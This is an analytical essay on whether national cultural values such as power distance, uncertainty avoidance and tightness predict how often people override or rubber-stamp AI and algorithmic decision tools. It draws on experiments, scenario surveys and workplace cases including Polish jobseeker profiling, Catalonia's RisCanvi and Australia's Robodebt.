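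Chien and colleagues list this experiment and a 2009 study by Rau and colleagues among the few studies that considered culture and trust in automation before their own. Those robots were also much less capable than the AI tools people now use at work.

### How much of an AI's email people keep

In *AI-Generated Email Drafts Shift Culturally Distinctive Communication Styles in Professional Email*, Sakai, Shoda and colleagues (2026) had full-time employees in Japan and the United States write three emails to an imaginary supervisor. Writing in their own language, the employees asked for a favour, disagreed with a decision or refused a task. They wrote the first email alone. For the other two, they could click a button to get a draft, then edit it, send it unchanged or ignore it. Recent language models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, wrote the drafts. One draft was direct and the other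 was indirect and apologetic.

The main analysis covers the 86 Japanese and 89 American participants who asked for both drafts. These are the average shares of their final emails that came from the draft:

| | Direct draft | Apologetic draft |
|---|---|---|
| Japanese participants | 87% | 90% |
| American participants | 94.5% | 94% |

When participants used an AI draft, both groups kept nearly all of it, and the Americans kept slightly more. But among participants who could request two drafts, 97% of the Japanese asked for both, compared with 64% of the Americans. If an email written without a draft counts as 0%, the Japanese kept more, averaging about 86% across all participants, compared with somewhere between 60% and 70% for the Americans. Leaving out people who refuse the AI's help is also a problem in the hospital example in which uneasy doctors could opt out of using a tool.

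Japan's UAI is twice that of the United States, so the Japanese participants' readiness to use the drafts doesn't fit the idea that uncertainty avoidance makes people shun AI. Sakai and colleagues instead suggest general attitudes toward AI as an explanation. In a 2025 survey by the Pew Research Center, 50% of Americans were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, compared with 28% of Japanese people. Some of the Americans who refused both drafts said they wanted to express their own feelings or didn't trust AI with delicate matters. Sakai and colleagues also cite an experiment by Agarwal and colleagues in which Indian participants accepted 25% of an AI's autocomplete suggestions and Americans accepted 19%.

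No single version of an email is correct, so keeping a draft isn't over-reliance in the way that attacking the wrong target is. But participants accepted drafts that clashed with how they normally wrote. Japanese participants who received the direct draft used 3.7 fewer markers of politeness and indirectness per 100 words than in the email they had written alone, while Americans who received the apologetic draft used 4.9 more.

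The Japanese participants edited the direct draft a little more than the apologetic one. Sakai and colleagues suggest that a blunt email to a superior is riskier in Japan, where workplace hierarchies are more pronounced. If that is right, respect for a boss led people to change more of the machine's draft. The effect was only about 3.5 percentage points, but participants were writing to an imaginary boss and did not send the emails.

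## Scenario experiments with professionals and the public

In a scenario experiment, people in several countries read the same case, receive advice on it and make a decision. The cases are easy to translate and quick to answer, so researchers can reach managers and bank staff who would not spend an afternoon on a drone simulation. Researchers can also vary who gives or endorses the advice, which matters for the arguments about power distance. These studies usually measure culture poorly. Most record only where participants live, so anyone explaining the results by power distance or uncertainty avoidance has to infer participants' values from their country.

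### Managers in seven countries

Cerar, Minbaeva and Nell (2026), in *Reliance on AI in Augmented Strategic Decision-Making*, gave 172 managers in seven countries a written case about using AI advice in a strategic decision. Managers in culturally tighter countries relied on the AI more, and government endorsement of AI increased their reliance further.

A tight country has strict norms and little tolerance for people who break them. Tightness, power distance and uncertainty avoidance can each stop a person from overriding an AI tool, but for different reasons. Suppose a tool advises a manager not to buy a competitor, and she disagrees. If power distance stops her, she is worried about the boss who chose the tool. If uncertainty avoidance stops her, she dislikes having to settle an open question herself. If tightness stops her, she knows that everyone around her, including her subordinates,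 would find it odd to ignore the tool.

Tightness, uncertainty avoidance and power distance can still overlap. Hedrih (2026), in *Study explores how cultural tightness shapes personality and political beliefs*, describes research in which people from tighter American states had a higher need for certainty and were more likely to endorse right-wing authoritarianism. The need for certainty sounds like uncertainty avoidance, and right-wing authoritarianism has something in common with power distance. Cerar and colleagues describe the norms of tight cultures as "hierarchically defined", and Copenhagen Business School's *Why do managers across countries differ in their reliance on AI?* lists hierarchies among the things that shape managers' responses there. Some of the apparent effect of tightness could therefore be an effect of power distance. To separate them, a researcher would need countries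 that are tight but egalitarian, and a set of seven countries can include few of those.

Tightness should make people follow whatever the local norm is, so it should reduce reliance on AI advice in a tight country where managers look down on it. The finding makes sense only if the norms in the tighter countries favoured AI, and government endorsement could create such norms. Sui, Shen and Zhou found the opposite effect for a different kind of product in *Impact of cultural tightness on consumers' preference for anthropomorphic AI services*, so tight cultures evidently don't favour AI in general. In more than 12,000 product reviews and four experiments, tightness made consumers less keen on AI services that resemble humans, apparently because it made them more anxious about social interaction.

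*The nature and utility of cultural tightness–looseness* argues that the main questionnaire for measuring tightness probably captures people's unfounded stereotypes about their own nation. It adds that tightness is hard to tell apart from collectivism, that people in different societies understand the concept differently, and that the scores correlate weakly with most of the things they should predict.

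### Why 172 managers are seven data points

Tightness is a country-level measure, so all the managers in one country share the same value, and seven countries give only seven data points however many managers answer. With so few, a correlation between tightness and average reliance has to reach about 0.75 to be statistically significant, and one unusual country can produce or remove it.

A standard formula shows how much information the individual managers add:

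effective sample = *N* / (1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ)

Here *N* is the number of managers, *m* is the number per country, and ρ is the share of the variation in reliance that lies between countries. If ρ is 0.1, the 172 managers, about 25 in each of seven countries, provide as much information for a question about countries as about 51 independent managers would. Recruiting ten times as many managers in the same seven countries would raise that number only to about 68. Recruiting 172 managers from 43 countries, four in each, would raise it to about 132.

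The result on endorsement has the same limit. Even if researchers perfectly measured how much endorsement changes reliance within each country, they would have only seven effects to compare with tightness. The countries could also differ in wealth or in managers' experience with AI.

Cerar and colleagues' findings come closest to the prediction that people override a tool less when their superiors back it. But a national government is a remote superior, and its endorsement may reassure managers that AI is safe or legal without making them feel pressure to obey.

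### Hiring and lending in Italy and Germany

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran a much larger experiment in only two countries, recruiting 1,411 human resources and banking professionals, about half in each (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*).

The applicants were real people, 528 Italians and Germans who had earlier done timed sums and played a trust game. In the game, they received money from a lender, which was tripled, and decided how much to send back. The professionals then saw 12 pairs of these applicants, with each person's gender, age, nationality, education, income and interview score, and chose one from each pair to "hire" or "lend to". Their pay depended on how many sums a chosen applicant had done or how much money the applicant had returned. Bankers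 earned €4.40 on average and human resources staff €6.00.

A third of the professionals chose alone, a third had a "fair" AI and a third had a "generic" one. Both AIs graded the applicants. The fair one ignored gender and nationality, while the generic one strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told participants about this, and warned those with the generic AI that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

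Participants followed the two AIs at the same low rate. Even when an AI graded one applicant two points above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Most participants would have earned significantly more by always following the AI, but they earned no more than people who had no AI. Gaudeul and colleagues call this algorithm aversion, a tendency to reject an algorithm's advice even when it would help, and report no automation bias.

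*Fair decision-making* (2024), a summary by the Commission's EU Policy Lab, slightly overstates the result when it reports that overseers "largely ignored AI advice", because the advice changed whom they chose. Without AI, participants favoured women over men with similar profiles. With the fair AI this preference disappeared, and with the generic AI they favoured men. A weak influence can have this effect if it is nearly always in the same direction. Suppose a man and a woman are equally likely to be chosen, and a recommendation raises a candidate's chances by five percentage points. If the AI almost always recommends the man, participants will choose the man in about 55 of every 100 such pairs, even though they reject the AI's choice in the other 45.

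### Italians, Germans and their employers

Italy scores 15 points higher than Germany on PDI and 10 points higher on UAI. Gaudeul and colleagues did not measure participants' cultural values, and they compared the two countries by which applicants participants preferred rather than by how often participants followed the AI. Participants in both countries preferred applicants of their own nationality.

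This home bias would complicate any comparison of override rates. The generic AI favoured Germans, so an Italian banker might override it out of loyalty to Italian applicants, while a German with the same attitude to authority agreed with it. The 474 participants who had the fair AI (241 in Italy and 233 in Germany) would give a cleaner test. Each made 12 choices, so the sample is large enough to detect a gap of roughly three percentage points if the choices are independent. The data are public, so someone could run this comparison. But with only two countries, a gap could be due to uncertainty avoidance, power distance or something else, such as banking practice.

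The researchers also interviewed 13 of the participants and held group sessions with them. The interviewees saw themselves as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. They put the company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness when the two conflicted. This fits the argument that people defer more to the management behind a tool than to the tool itself. It also shows that such deference occurs in countries with moderate or low power distance, although we cannot tell from 13 volunteers whether it is stronger in Italy.

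Interviewees wanted more guidance on when to override an AI, and *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), another EU Policy Lab summary, makes clearer guidelines one of its main recommendations. The interviewees also complained that nobody told them whether they or the AI had been right. Most people would want guidance in that position, whatever their culture, so the wish for clear instructions may not reflect uncertainty avoidance.

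Participants were more willing to let AI analyse data than guide a decision, and least willing to trust it with impressions of a person, such as an interview score. They also accepted it more easily for trivial decisions. The same person might therefore follow a tool on one kind of question and override it on another, and a single score for their country, or even for their own values, would not capture that difference.

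### Friend or enemy aircraft

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) surveyed 1,000 adults in each of nine countries: Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States. This is a better set of countries for testing Hofstede's scores. China and Sweden are a particularly useful pair because their UAIs are almost identical (30 and 29) but their PDIs are far apart (80 and 31).

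Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an adversary's. An AI algorithm or a human analyst then gave an opinion, and participants could keep their answer or switch. The instructions said that the adviser either had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still being tested and trained. Each participant completed ten rounds, some without advice.

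Participants changed their answer in 23% of the rounds in which they received advice, but this understates how persuasive the advice was. There were only two possible answers, and the researchers randomly made the advice right half the time, so it contradicted the participant's first answer in about half of the rounds. If participants changed their answer only when the advice contradicted it, they did so in about 46% of those rounds.

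Random advice also makes it hard to say who relied on it too much. A description of extensive testing gave people a good reason to listen, but the advice was no more accurate than chance. The participants were hardly better, averaging 2.65 correct answers in five practice rounds. The experiment is therefore a better measure of how easily people let an adviser change their minds than of whether they were right to do so.

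People who knew a little about AI were the easiest to persuade. These are the estimated chances of switching after AI advice:

| | Lowest level | Peak | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity with AI | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Knowledge of AI | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| Experience with AI | 20% | 25% | 18% |

Switching also varied with skill at the task. Participants who got every practice round wrong switched in over 25% of rounds with AI advice, compared with 18% for those with perfect practice scores.

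Horowitz and Kahn did not measure cultural values. Their regressions give each country its own baseline, so the estimates for knowledge and experience compare people within the same country. This is a sensible way to study AI knowledge, but it removes differences between countries from these estimates, and the published results leave out the baselines. The experiment therefore can't show whether Chinese participants deferred more often than Swedish ones.

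It does show why a simple comparison of countries could mislead. If most people in one country had barely heard of AI and most people in another were moderately familiar with it, their switching rates could differ by up to ten percentage points without any difference in values. Because switching rises and then falls as familiarity increases, a country of novices and a country of experts could also have similar rates. A test of the PDI or UAI would have to adjust for AI background, and with nine countries a correlation would still need to reach about 0.67 to be significant.

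### Trust in algorithms in 20 countries

*Factors influencing trust in algorithmic decision-making* (2025) covered more countries but did not give participants a task with advice to accept or reject. Its 1,921 participants, recruited through social media, rated how likely they would be to trust an algorithm, and to recommend it to others, in 12 scenarios. Six had low stakes, such as choosing a restaurant, and six had high stakes, such as shortlisting job applicants or deciding which patients to treat first.

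The analysis included each participant's country of residence but not Hofstede's scores or a measure of personal values. After adjustment for age, gender, statistical literacy and familiarity with AI, only three countries differed significantly in trust from Armenia, the baseline. On a scale from 0 to 5, trust was 0.24 points lower in Japan, 0.16 lower in the United Kingdom and 0.12 lower in the United States. One additional point of self-rated familiarity, also on a scale from 0 to 5, was associated with 0.55 points more trust, over twice the gap between Japan and Armenia.

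Across the 17 countries that have their own Hofstede scores, the study's country estimates of trust correlate at about 0.37 with PDI and 0.35 with UAI. Neither correlation is significant, since with 17 countries a correlation must reach 0.48. Both also depend on a few countries. Excluding Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States lowers the correlation with PDI to about 0.16. Excluding only Japan raises the correlation with UAI to about 0.62, which would be significant.

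The sign for UAI is positive, though we would expect a negative one if people in uncertainty-avoiding countries distrusted unfamiliar systems. Viberg and colleagues also found a small positive association among the teachers they surveyed. The sign for PDI is consistent with the idea that hierarchical societies accept automated authority, but also with Howell's finding that people in richer countries trust AI less.

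Statistical literacy had opposite effects on trust in high-stakes and low-stakes scenarios. A participant who answered every statistics question correctly would be expected to score about 0.6 points lower on trust than one who answered none correctly when the stakes were high, and about 0.6 points higher when they were low. A country's average trust therefore depends on which scenarios the researchers chose. They acknowledge that people in different cultures may disagree about which decisions have high stakes.

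### India and the OECD

Agrawal, Kandul and colleagues (2023), in *From OECD to India*, recorded both what people thought of an adviser and whether they followed its advice. They recruited 302 people in India and 351 in OECD countries, mostly in Europe and North America, to act as drone operators in a simulation. Some tried to save as many people as possible in a rescue, and others tried to minimise deaths while defending against a terrorist attack.

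Participants had 30 seconds to choose among three options for each decision. They had to weigh helping the most people on average against having the best chance of helping at least someone. An AI or a human expert recommended one of these two approaches, each half the time. In some versions, the expert had already decided and the participant could intervene.

Agrawal and colleagues note that India scores higher than Western countries on power distance and collectivism, but they inferred culture from where participants lived and did not measure it. The following rates of rejecting AI advice come from their regressions, which analyse the two groups separately:

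| | OECD | India |
|---|---|---|
| Defence, first stage of the game | 49% | 46% |
| Defence, fourth stage | 36% | 47% |
| Rescue, first stage | 55% | 42% |
| Rescue, fourth stage | 42% | 43% |

Averaged over all four stages and both scenarios, the rates are about 46% and 47%. The Indian participants overrode less in the first stage, as expected if they saw the adviser as an authority. By the end, the OECD participants followed the advice at least as often as the Indian participants. The paper contradicts itself on whether OECD participants followed more or less advice in rescues. The table uses the regression result, in which they followed less.

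Neither group distinguished between the AI and the human expert when deciding whether to follow advice. The advice may not have influenced them much. A participant who ignored it and always chose the option with the best chance of helping someone would have rejected it exactly half the time. It is also impossible to say whether the participants relied on the advice too much, because neither approach was objectively correct.

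Trust and behaviour did not match here, as was also the case among Turkish students with the target finder. OECD participants rated the AI about half a point more capable than the human expert, while Indian participants rated the human slightly higher. The Indian ratings don't resemble the "AI authority" that Kapania and colleagues described in India, or the results of an earlier study by Homburg and Merkle, which Agrawal and colleagues cite. In that study, Indian participants who saw a picture of the humanoid robot Pepper rated it higher on trust, reliability and expertise than Americans or Germans did.

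The groups differed most in how they assigned responsibility. Indian participants rated the AI's responsibility for outcomes at about 4.5 on a seven-point scale, compared with 2.6 in the OECD group. They also assigned more responsibility to the AI's programmers and sellers, but they held themselves just as responsible as the OECD participants did, so they were not simply shifting blame. Overall, the Indian participants did not override the AI less, although that would be expected if sharing responsibility with a machine made it safer to follow.

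Agrawal and colleagues attribute this result mainly to collectivism, since people in a collectivist society may hold everyone who contributed to an outcome responsible. *AI and culture* (2024), a review of research on individualism and collectivism, similarly suggests that collectivists may see AI as an extension of themselves, while individualists see it as external and a possible threat to their autonomy. India differs from most of the OECD countries on both collectivism and power distance, so this comparison cannot separate their effects.

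The study also can't isolate the effect of culture very well. The Indian participants were ten years older on average, and 81% of them had studied mathematics, compared with 36% of the OECD group. 24% were women, compared with 58% of the OECD group. The researchers adjusted for such differences when they analysed trust and responsibility, but not when they analysed whether people followed advice. They also recruited the two groups through different websites, whose users may differ in how seriously they take such games.

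### Predictions and results

These are the predictions on which the scenario experiments have some bearing:

| Prediction | Result | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| **PDI:** fewer overrides if the tool is an authority | Agrawal and colleagues: override rates in India and the OECD about equal overall | Poor |
| **PDI:** fewer overrides if superiors back the tool | Cerar and colleagues: endorsement raised reliance in tighter countries | Good only if tightness can stand in for PDI |
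| **UAI:** unease with unfamiliar tools | *Factors influencing trust in algorithmic decision-making*: trust slightly higher in high-UAI countries | Poor, but the relationship is not significant |
| **UAI:** fewer overrides if procedure favours accepting | Gaudeul and colleagues: interviewees wanted guidance on overriding | Untested, as there was no procedure to follow |

### Decisions without a boss

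The professionals in Italy and Germany said in interviews that they would not challenge their company's guidelines, yet participants in the experiment rejected the AI's preferred applicant 45% of the time. Unlike the professionals, the participants had no company guidelines to follow and would not have to explain an override to anyone. If a bank used the same software and required staff to justify every override, the rate might fall to 5%. The experiment provides no basis for predicting how far it would fall in Italy compared with Germany.

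Scenario experiments are particularly weak tests of the idea that power distance works through fear of disagreeing with managers. A written case can mention a boss, but participants face no consequences for displeasing an imaginary one. Fear of blame is hard to test for the same reason, since a decision in a scenario can't lead to a real lawsuit or a patient's death.

Culture may also influence how people answer researchers. Participants who are used to deferring to authority may say they would trust an algorithm because they think the researcher wants them to. A survey of stated trust would not distinguish these answers from deference to the algorithm. *Factors influencing trust in algorithmic decision-making* mentions the general problem of socially desirable answers and recommends directly observing how people use algorithms.

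Short experiments are also unlikely to produce much rubber-stamping, because participants have little time to grow complacent about a tool. In the experiment by Gaudeul and colleagues, participants judged 12 pairs of strangers and never learned whether the AI had been right. A loan officer who has watched the same software approve thousands of good customers, and has 60 applications to finish that day, has much more reason to click "confirm" without reading.

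## Records of overriding and rubber-stamping in real workplaces

Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used software that sorted unemployed people into three categories, and a counsellor could accept or change each result. Counsellors changed 0.58% of the results. Unlike the participants in the experiments, they had heavy workloads, managers and a ministry that could see every change they made. Poland has high estimated scores for both power distance (68) and uncertainty avoidance (93), so the low rate is consistent with the prediction that deference reduces overrides, but the way the job centres worked could explain it just as well.

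### Profiling jobseekers in Poland

The software's questionnaire had 24 questions. The software filled in eight answers, such as the person's age and education, from existing records, and the counsellor entered the other 16 after an interview. The score then put the person in profile I (the highest "employment potential"), II or III (the lowest). According to HIIG, a Berlin institute for internet research, 2% of the unemployed were in profile I, 65% in profile II and 33% in profile III. People in profile III lost access to most of the job centres' programmes and could not appeal.

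*Changing social citizenship through information technology*, by Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, takes the 0.58% figure from a 2015 ministry letter. One reason they give for the low rate is that counsellors had to type a justification for each change, which took time, and the ministry could inspect what they wrote. The software also displayed a highlighted warning that it recorded all changes of profile.

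Some local managers discouraged or banned overrides because they feared scrutiny from above, according to *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a paper by the European Data Protection Supervisor. This is consistent with power distance working through deference to management, but counsellors might also avoid overrides because of the extra paperwork.

The counsellor also had little time to learn anything that might contradict the computer. In 2014 there were 234 unemployed people per counsellor. The average interview in December of that year took 5.2 minutes, or about 20 seconds for each of the 16 questions. In 2015, 69% of interviews took four minutes or less.

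The job centres also gained little from overriding profiles. Those that got more people into work received extra money for staff bonuses, so they had reason to concentrate on people likely to find a job. One counsellor called it "a big plus" that she didn't have to look after people in profile III. To help a promising person in profile I, a job centre could use an exception that gave him services meant for profile II without changing his profile.

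### Changing the answers instead of the result

Counsellors used their own judgement far more than the 0.58% suggests, but they did so before the software produced a result. They recorded what made it hard for each person to take up work, and the form's 22 possible answers included neither homelessness nor a criminal record. One counsellor ticked "too much competition" for homeless people whose main problem was having no address. Counsellors also recorded what people were ready to do to find work. If someone said he would commute three hours a day, but only for good pay, the counsellor had to decide whether that counted as a yes.

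Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska also describe a strategy counsellors could use to make sure a homeless person ended up in profile III, regardless of the automated score.

Adjusting the answers lowers the recorded override rate. Suppose the software would put 100 people in profile II if the counsellor entered their answers literally, but she thinks ten of them belong in profile III. She adjusts the answers of nine so that the software puts them in profile III, and changes the final result for the tenth. The logged override rate is 1%, although she imposed her own view in 10% of cases.

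A counsellor who fears the ministry has a good reason to interpret answers generously instead of changing the profile, because the ministry can see only the change. High power distance could therefore hide overrides without making them rarer. This is speculation, but the Polish figure doesn't rule it out.

### Counsellors under the same national culture

The ministry's letter also gives the share of counsellors who had ever changed a profile, which was 49.3%. If every counsellor had handled 234 cases and been equally likely to change each one, the share would have been much higher:

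1 − (1 − 0.0058)^234 ≈ 0.74

So fewer counsellors made changes than would be expected by chance. With equal caseloads, half the counsellors had an override rate of zero and the other half averaged about 1.2%. They all worked in Poland and used the same software, so Poland's PDI and UAI cannot explain the difference.

The managers' bans might explain the concentration of overrides. The rate should be close to zero in an office where the manager prohibits them, while counsellors elsewhere remain free to make them. Unequal caseloads could also explain some of the concentration, and 234 is the number of unemployed people per counsellor, which may differ from the number of profiles each had assigned. The gap between zero and 1.2% is also small in absolute terms, as even the counsellors who did override rarely did so.

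Sztandar-Sztanderska (2025), in *How Context Matters*, sorts the influences on Polish counsellors' oversight into four types: policy, organisation, professionalism and technology. National culture is not among them, but a study of one country could hardly have identified it as an influence.

### Risk levels in Catalan prisons

Spain scores somewhat lower than Poland on both indices, with a PDI of 57 and a UAI of 86. Since 2009, prisons in Catalonia have used RisCanvi, a tool that estimates the risk that a prisoner will reoffend, harm himself, attack others in prison or fail to return from leave. Psychologists, social workers and other staff interview the prisoner and rate him on up to 43 factors. The full version then gives a risk level of low, medium or high, and one of about 100 "validators" confirms or changes that level.

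Jordi Camps, a Catalan justice official, says in AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled* that RisCanvi's result matches the validators' decision "in 95% of cases, if not more". That implies validators override it in at most 5% of cases, but the figure is his estimate in an interview, not a published count.

Agreeing with a risk level is also different from accepting a recommendation. Camps points out that the risk level doesn't determine whether a prisoner is released. A loan officer can accept a low credit score as accurate and still lend the money. Staff could therefore agree with 95% of the levels and still make many decisions that the levels alone would not suggest.

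The 95% agreement could have innocent explanations or reflect rubber-stamping. Staff supply the ratings that the tool works from, so its output already reflects much of what they think. Castillo Ocaranza, a researcher who has studied RisCanvi, reports that the tool is about as accurate as human experts and that prison officials think well of it. In focus groups described in *A Comparative User Study of Human Predictions in Algorithm-Supported Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2022), professionals did not foresee using a fully automated system but liked having a tool to double-check difficult cases. However, Eticas Foundation, which audits algorithms, says that staff mostly seem to accept the result by default.

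### Who gets the blame

Martínez Cristóbal (2026), in *El Estado algorítmico y la abdicación del criterio humano*, argues that Spanish officials have strong reasons not to contradict such tools. An official who contradicts one must justify the decision to her superiors in a detailed report. If a prisoner she released commits a crime, she takes the blame alone. If she had followed the tool, people would have treated the crime as a statistical error. He bases his argument on laws, audits and earlier research, not on interviews with prison staff.

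The argument is plausible, but fear of blame should discourage staff mainly from lowering risk levels. An official who lowers a prisoner's level may be blamed if he is released and reoffends. Raising it is much less risky for the official, because a prisoner who stays inside cannot show that he would have behaved well outside. Castillo Ocaranza reports that RisCanvi tends to be more lenient than officials, which would give them more occasions to raise a level than to lower one. A single rate of agreement doesn't show whether the missing overrides are increases or decreases.

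A risk score can also help defend a decision in court. Many Spanish prisons use a simpler tool, a 1993 table of ten risk factors, when they consider temporary release. In 2024, more than 200 provincial court decisions cited the table as a compelling reason to grant or refuse release, according to Civio's *Spanish prisons use a 30-year-old algorithm to decide on temporary releases* (2025).

### How often RisCanvi is wrong

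*Informe Tiresias* (2024), an audit by the data company Dribia Data Research, compared RisCanvi's ratings with what prisoners later did. The full version of RisCanvi missed 72% of the prisoners who later reoffended violently, rating them below high risk, and it rated 10% of those who did not as high risk. When one prisoner is picked at random from each group, the tool scores the violent reoffender higher about 68% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Similar tools in the United States and Britain do about as well or slightly better.

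Suppose five in every 100 prisoners reoffend violently, in line with the low rates the audit describes. At these error rates, the tool would fail to rate about 3.6 of the five as high risk and wrongly rate about 9.4 of the other 95 as high risk, making 13 errors. If validators changed 5% of the levels, or five, and every change corrected an error, eight errors would remain.

By the definition in the loan example, those eight are cases of over-reliance, which seems harsh on the validators. If a prisoner with an estimated 30% risk never reoffends, that does not prove the estimate wrong, and a validator could not have learned whether he would reoffend by reading carefully. The minimum of *e* − *o* is more useful for a forged payslip, which an officer can detect, than for a forecast.

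The result also depends on how one treats a medium rating. The audit counts it as a miss, while an older Catalan report counted it as a warning. Counted as a warning, the tool caught 77% of reoffenders but also flagged 43% of the people who did not reoffend. Because few prisoners reoffended, 82% of those it flagged did not. Eticas Foundation gives 42.7% as the share of flagged prisoners who did not reoffend, but that figure appears to be the share of non-reoffenders who were flagged.

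### Prisoners without a valid assessment

RisCanvi assessments are valid for six months, but *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (Singh and Castillo, 2026) found from the records that most prisoners go longer between them. Complete assessments are reliably available only towards the end of a sentence, partly because Catalan law requires one before release.

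Ara's *A study warns that 80% of prisoners involved in violent incidents had* (2025) reports that 5,785 of the 7,302 prisoners involved in violent incidents between 2017 and 2022, or 79%, had no valid assessment at the time. Staff had no current risk level to follow or override for those prisoners.

An override rate covers only the cases in which someone used the tool. Staff who skip it when they are busy can agree with it 95% of the time and still make many decisions without it. If Spain's high UAI made prison staff stick to procedure, one would not expect them to skip the tool, although staff shortages could delay assessments in any country.

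### Police officers and judges in Spain

Spanish police use another tool, VioGén, to assess the risk that a victim of domestic violence will be attacked again. According to the EDPS, an external audit found that officers followed it in 95% of cases. The EDPS notes that such close agreement may reflect trust but also raises doubts about whether officers exercise their own judgement.

In the Basque Country, police and judges use a different tool. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute summarises research on a case in which the tool rated a woman's husband as low risk, but the judge disagreed and treated her as being at high risk. Judges have much more authority to disagree than police officers do, and this one chose the cautious option, which is easier to defend. A single case doesn't show how often people override the tool, however, and the EDPS reports that others in the Basque system sometimes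 followed the scores uncritically, often having had too little training to interpret them.

### Countries with lower scores

Rubber-stamping also occurs where power distance is low, as in Australia (PDI 36, UAI 51). From 2016 to 2019, the country's welfare agency used Robodebt, an automated system that compared people's tax records with the income they had reported and issued debt notices when the two didn't match. Employees were formally responsible for reviewing the notices, but the EDPS reports that many processed them without proper review because internal policies and performance targets prioritized the number of notices over their accuracy.

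A clearer example would be hard to find. Managers' targets were evidently enough to produce this behavior, even in a country with a low PDI, and deference to a machine had little to do with it.

In Britain, which scores 35 on both uncertainty avoidance and power distance, police in Durham introduced a tool in 2017 that rated suspects' risk of reoffending as low, moderate or high. According to the EDPS, officers made the final decision on custody or rehabilitation but frequently followed the tool, though it does not give a rate.

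American officers who supervise offenders can usually override the risk level a tool assigns. Supporters see this as part of professional judgement, but the full title of *Risk Assessment Overrides* describes overrides as shuffling the risk deck "without any improvements in prediction". Even if Americans (PDI 40, UAI 46) overrode such tools more often than Spaniards, that would not show they were better overseers.

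### What an overseer needs

The EDPS adopts four conditions for effective oversight from a 2024 paper by Sterz and colleagues. The overseer needs a way to intervene, enough information to judge the system's output, the agency to override it, and intentions that suit the role, such as wanting decisions to be fair. Article 14 of the EU AI Act in effect requires an override button for high-risk systems, but the button meets only the first of these conditions.

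The Polish counsellors had an override option, but they lacked time and clear guidance, and some had managers who would not let them use it. Catalan prison staff know their prisoners much better than the counsellors knew their clients, but the audit recommends a new model partly because it would show how much each factor contributed to an individual's result. Under Robodebt, employees pursued the wrong aim because of their targets, and more information would not have fixed that.

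The EDPS adds that overseers have agency only if they do not fear explicit or implicit consequences for overriding. Of the EDPS's conditions, this is the one that power distance most plausibly affects. The professionals in Italy and Germany who would not challenge their employers' guidelines show that such fear, or something like it, also exists in countries with moderate scores. The other conditions have much less to do with national values. In any culture, five minutes per person is too little time for a counsellor, and hiring more counsellors would help.

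The EDPS recommends that training include examples of the system's failures, and suggests that overseers could record their own judgement before they see the output. These records would also help people comparing countries, because they would show whether an overseer agreed with the tool independently or changed her mind to match it. None of the Polish or Spanish figures show this.

### Comparing the rates

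Few of these cases come with a number:

| Tool | PDI | UAI | What overseers did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobseeker profiling, Poland | 68 | 93 | Changed 0.58% of results |
| RisCanvi, Spain | 57 | 86 | Changed 5% of risk levels or fewer |
| VioGén, Spain | 57 | 86 | Departed from the tool in about 5% of cases |
| Robodebt, Australia | 36 | 51 | Many processed notices without proper review |
| Durham police tool, Britain | 35 | 35 | Frequently followed the tool |

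Poland has higher scores than Spain and fewer overrides, but this is weak evidence of a cultural effect because a straight line will fit any two countries with different scores and different rates. If we draw a line through Poland and Spain for each score (taking Spain's rate as 5%) and extend it to China, the predicted override rate is about −4% using power distance and about 40% using uncertainty avoidance.

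The rates also measure different things. The Polish figure covers every profile that counsellors assigned, the RisCanvi figure is an estimate of how often validators agree with a risk level, and the VioGén figure comes from an outside audit. The number of categories and how common each one is probably affect the rates too. The three Polish profiles had shares of 2%, 65% and 33%, so two people assigning them at random in those proportions would agree 53% of the time. With ten equally common categories, they would agree only 10% of the time, so users of such a tool would probably override it more.

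Most of these tools also became known because something had gone wrong, or because campaigners and auditors suspected that it had. Benefits offices where staff read the files and correct the mistakes rarely attract such attention, so they may be common in Poland, Spain and Australia without appearing in these cases.

Culture could still reduce overrides by shaping workplace rules. Organisations in countries with high power distance may be more likely to demand a written justification for every override, or to let managers ban overrides. If so, a researcher who adjusted for the rules would wrongly conclude that culture made no difference. To test this, researchers would have to compare both the rules that employers write in many countries and what their staff do under them.

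## Tests of the scores, and of applying them to one person or workplace

Comparing override rates with PDI or UAI makes sense only if the scores measure what their names suggest. Power distance has held up better in independent tests than uncertainty avoidance, although it is hard to distinguish from individualism. Even a perfectly accurate score for Poland would be a poor guide to one Polish counsellor, because people within a country differ far more than country averages do.

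### IBM's staff as stand-ins for nations

McSweeney (2002) called Hofstede's model "a triumph of faith" and "a failure of analysis". Among other things, he objected to describing whole nations from a survey of the subsidiaries of one company, IBM. Hofstede (2002), in *Dimensions do not exist*, replied that he had measured differences between nations, which any set of equivalent samples can show, so IBM's staff could be unusual as long as they were unusual in the same way in every country.

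If that condition fails, the measured gap between two countries can be far from the true one. Suppose the true averages for power distance are 75 in one country and 45 in another. If IBM's staff score 20 points below their compatriots in both places, the measured gap is still 30. But people who dislike hierarchy might be drawn to an American employer mainly in the first country. If IBM's staff there score 30 points below their compatriots, and those in the second country only five points below, the measured gap shrinks to five.

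Hofstede had some evidence against this kind of distortion. While teaching at a Swiss business school in the early 1970s, he put questions from the IBM survey to 362 managers from other organisations and about 30 countries, and found the same major differences between countries. They all answered in English, so translation could not have caused the differences. However, the sample averaged only about 12 managers per country, and people who attend an international business school may be unusual in much the same way as IBM's staff.

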